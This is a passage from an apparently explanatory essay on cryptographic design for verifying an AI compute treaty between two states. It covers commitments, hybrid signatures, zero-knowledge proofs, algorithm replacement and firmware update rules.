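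**Committing.** Before a training run, State A commits to the settings and to the training data in the order it will be used. Shavit recommends committing before the run because State A does not yet know when the chips will save weights, so it cannot design a false transcript to match the saved weights. Each run should also start from weights generated from a short seed, so that State A cannot present one long run as several short ones. During training, State A commits to the intermediate versions of the model.

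State A divides each file into chunks of one mebibyte and makes two Halevi–Micali commitments to each chunk, one with each hash function. If the random matrix in each commitment has the same bit all the way along any given diagonal, the two commitments together take about 580 bytes. A joint Merkle tree then reduces all the commitments for a file to a 64-byte root. State A publishes the root, and other governments keep dated copies.

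The chips should hash their saved weights with both functions too. At Shavit's suggested rate of one copy per chip every ten days, 100,000 chips would save 10,000 copies a day, and the second hash would add only 320 kilobytes a day to the logs.

Each monitoring device signs every reading with ML-DSA. Once an hour, it collects that hour's readings in a joint Merkle tree and signs the root with the SHA-2 version of SLH-DSA. State B can use a reading immediately but treats it as provisional until the SLH-DSA signature arrives. Suppose State A learns to forge ML-DSA in 2038 and inserts a false reading at 14:20. State B rejects the reading because the root that the device signs at 15:00 does not include it.

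This pair still protects State B if a quantum computer breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, and it takes up only slightly more space than ML-DSA with Ed25519. The device's permanent key and every certificate below it must also use both algorithms. State A should insist on deterministic signing to limit hidden messages, and State B should insist on a casing that makes fault attacks difficult.

For 100,000 devices, the signatures take up about 190 terabytes a year, about a thousandth of the storage that Cankaya and colleagues allow for hashes in their worst case.

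State A sends its reports over a TLS 1.3 connection that uses the hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024. A Classic McEliece public key of similar strength is about one megabyte, too large for the TLS messages, so State B can send a new, signed McEliece key once a day by ordinary file transfer. State A uses that key to send back a secret, which both sides feed into TLS in the same way as a key delivered by courier. A third state that records the traffic then has to solve three different mathematical problems to read it.

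State A should choose these components because the encryption protects its secrets. But a leak at State B's end would expose those secrets whichever algorithms State A chose.

The states should not use the records' hashes to decide which records the inspectors open. If the rule were to open every record whose hash begins with eight zeros, State A could change an unimportant detail in an incriminating record until its hash no longer began with eight zeros. Baker and colleagues describe an attack of this kind.

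In 2042, after State A has published all its commitments, the states instead draw a random number by each committing to a value and then revealing it. Cankaya and colleagues use a similar procedure to choose the random values in their gateway's network traffic, so that neither side can hide messages in them.

If State A has falsified 0.1% of its records, opening 3,200 random ones has a 96% chance of revealing at least one false record, however many records there are. With one chunk per record, State A has to open about 3.4 gigabytes. The inspectors examine this data on a cluster that both sides trust and that releases only the result.

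State A can answer some questions with a zero-knowledge proof instead of opening its records. In 2023, Shavit considered such methods too slow for large training runs, so they suit short statements better, for example that the computation recorded in 200 committed logs totals less than the agreed limit.

Pairing-based proofs use an operation on elliptic curves that lets a verifier check multiplications of hidden numbers. The proofs can be as short as 192 bytes. They depend on public setup values, and anyone who knows the secret numbers behind these values can prove false statements. The states can create the values in turn, each mixing in a secret number and then destroying it. State B is safe from this kind of cheating as long as it destroys its own number, even if State A keeps the other.

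Hash-based proofs need no secret setup and should resist quantum computers, but they are often 100 kilobytes or larger. If State B demands both a hash-based proof and a pairing-based proof, State A has to break both a hash function and elliptic curves to prove a false statement. A quantum computer built in 2040 would not invalidate a pairing-based proof reliably dated to 2030.

Giving two proofs normally doubles the risk that one leaks. Here the added risk is small because some pairing-based systems, including the widely used Groth16, hide the data even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as State A has checked the setup values. The secrecy of the hash-based proof depends mainly on the random strings that State A adds before hashing. Faulty software could still leak the data in either system.

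Proving that a record matches its SHA-256 hash takes tens of thousands of elementary operations per block. Hash functions such as Poseidon, which are designed for these proofs, need far fewer, but they are newer and less thoroughly studied. If State A committed to its logs with Poseidon alone to save computing time, both proofs would depend on that one function. For short logs, the computation is small enough that the states can use SHA-256 and SHA3-256 inside the proofs.

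### Who may declare an algorithm broken

Over twenty years, the states will probably have to replace some of these components. The agreement should make it easy to add an algorithm and hard to remove one.

Suppose State A announces in 2036 that ML-DSA is broken and proposes to replace it with an algorithm whose signatures only State A knows how to forge. If the devices switch, State B unknowingly depends on SLH-DSA alone. If they add the new algorithm and keep ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, State A would have to forge all three signatures, so a false alarm creates work but does not weaken the evidence. Once State B has studied the new algorithm, it can agree to drop ML-DSA.

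Either state could therefore have the right to declare a component broken without giving a reason. Both would then have to add a replacement within, say, a year and renew any commitments that depended on the old component. Removing the old component would require both states' consent. Some public events should start the same process automatically, such as a published collision or a decision by either state's standards agency to withdraw the algorithm. The agreement should also set a threshold for theoretical attacks, so that the states don't wait for an actual collision, as many users of SHA-1 did.

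The right to add components needs limits where an addition could harm the other side. An extra hash function in the Halevi–Micali commitments cannot expose State A's records, so State B can add one freely. An extra proof system might leak those records, and an extra signature gives a device more room for hidden messages. In these two cases, State A should be able to reject an algorithm, but only if it accepts another from a list both states approved in advance.

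Old components can stay for a long time where they add little overhead. If each state added one hash function every five years and nobody removed any, there would be ten functions by 2047, and each file would need 320 published bytes. Extra signatures are more of a burden, because a fault in any one signer can block valid evidence.

### Reporting a secret break

A state that secretly breaks an algorithm has good reasons to keep quiet. It may want to forge evidence or read other countries' traffic, and reporting the break would reveal something about its abilities. The agreement cannot remove these incentives, but it can reduce what a state loses by reporting.

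A report should name the component, the property that has failed and a recommended deadline for replacing it. It does not have to describe the method of attack, but two states that share a protocol need more detail than the US warnings of December 2026 gave.

If State B discovers an attack, it can prove this to State A without explaining the method. For a signature algorithm, State A generates a new key pair and sends State B the public key and a random message. State B shows that it can forge signatures by returning a valid one. For a hash function, State A chooses a random opening text, and State B returns two different messages that begin with it and have the same hash. These messages may reveal part of the method, as Flame's certificate did. State B should therefore be free to withhold such a demonstration and still have the right to demand a replacement.

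Routine replacements would make a real warning less conspicuous. For example, the agreement could require each state to request one unexplained replacement every five years, whether or not it knew of a weakness. The other state could not tell whether such a request reflected a discovery. A state with an urgent warning might still have to make an extra request, which would attract attention.

None of this helps if State A breaks an algorithm and wants to cheat. To guard against that, State B has to rely on the second component and on renewals that happen whether or not anyone reports a problem.

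### Renewal dates and updates

The states should renew their commitments in 2032, 2037 and 2042, and sooner if either declares a hash function broken. They should review the list of approved algorithms two years before each renewal to leave time to write and test the software. If State A misses a renewal, State B should treat the affected records as if State A had refused to open them.

States need to choose algorithms earlier if they will be built into chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with integrated verification hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. If the states want a new permanent signature algorithm in most of these chips by 2042, they may have to choose it by 2034. A separate module next to the chip would be quicker to replace.

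Algorithm agility can become a weakness, as it did when TLS 1.2 let the two sides of a connection agree on MD5. The treaty software should therefore not negotiate algorithms. Each version of the protocol should have a number, a starting date and one fixed set of components. Once a version takes effect, devices and inspectors reject new evidence from any older version, but they can still check old evidence that has a reliable date.

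Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which a device stores the lowest permitted version number in secure memory and refuses any older firmware. Without it, State A could reinstall a genuine old version that still accepts a broken signature algorithm. If a new version is faulty, the states have to issue the repaired software under a higher number.

Both states should sign every update, each with ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, so that breaking one algorithm does not let anyone forge an approval. The greatest danger is an update that changes the rules for approving later updates, which Petrie and Aarne's design permits. If State B overlooked such a change in a long program, it could permanently lose its veto. The devices should therefore keep the approval rules apart from the rest of the software, and any change to those rules should require a separate signature from each state and a waiting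 period of several months.

A state can also misuse a veto. If SHA-256 were weakening, State A might benefit from blocking its replacement. The right to add a component solves this only if State A cannot delay the update indefinitely by refusing to sign it, so the treaty should set a deadline. After that, State B should treat readings from devices without the update as unconfirmed and demand physical inspections until State A has installed it.
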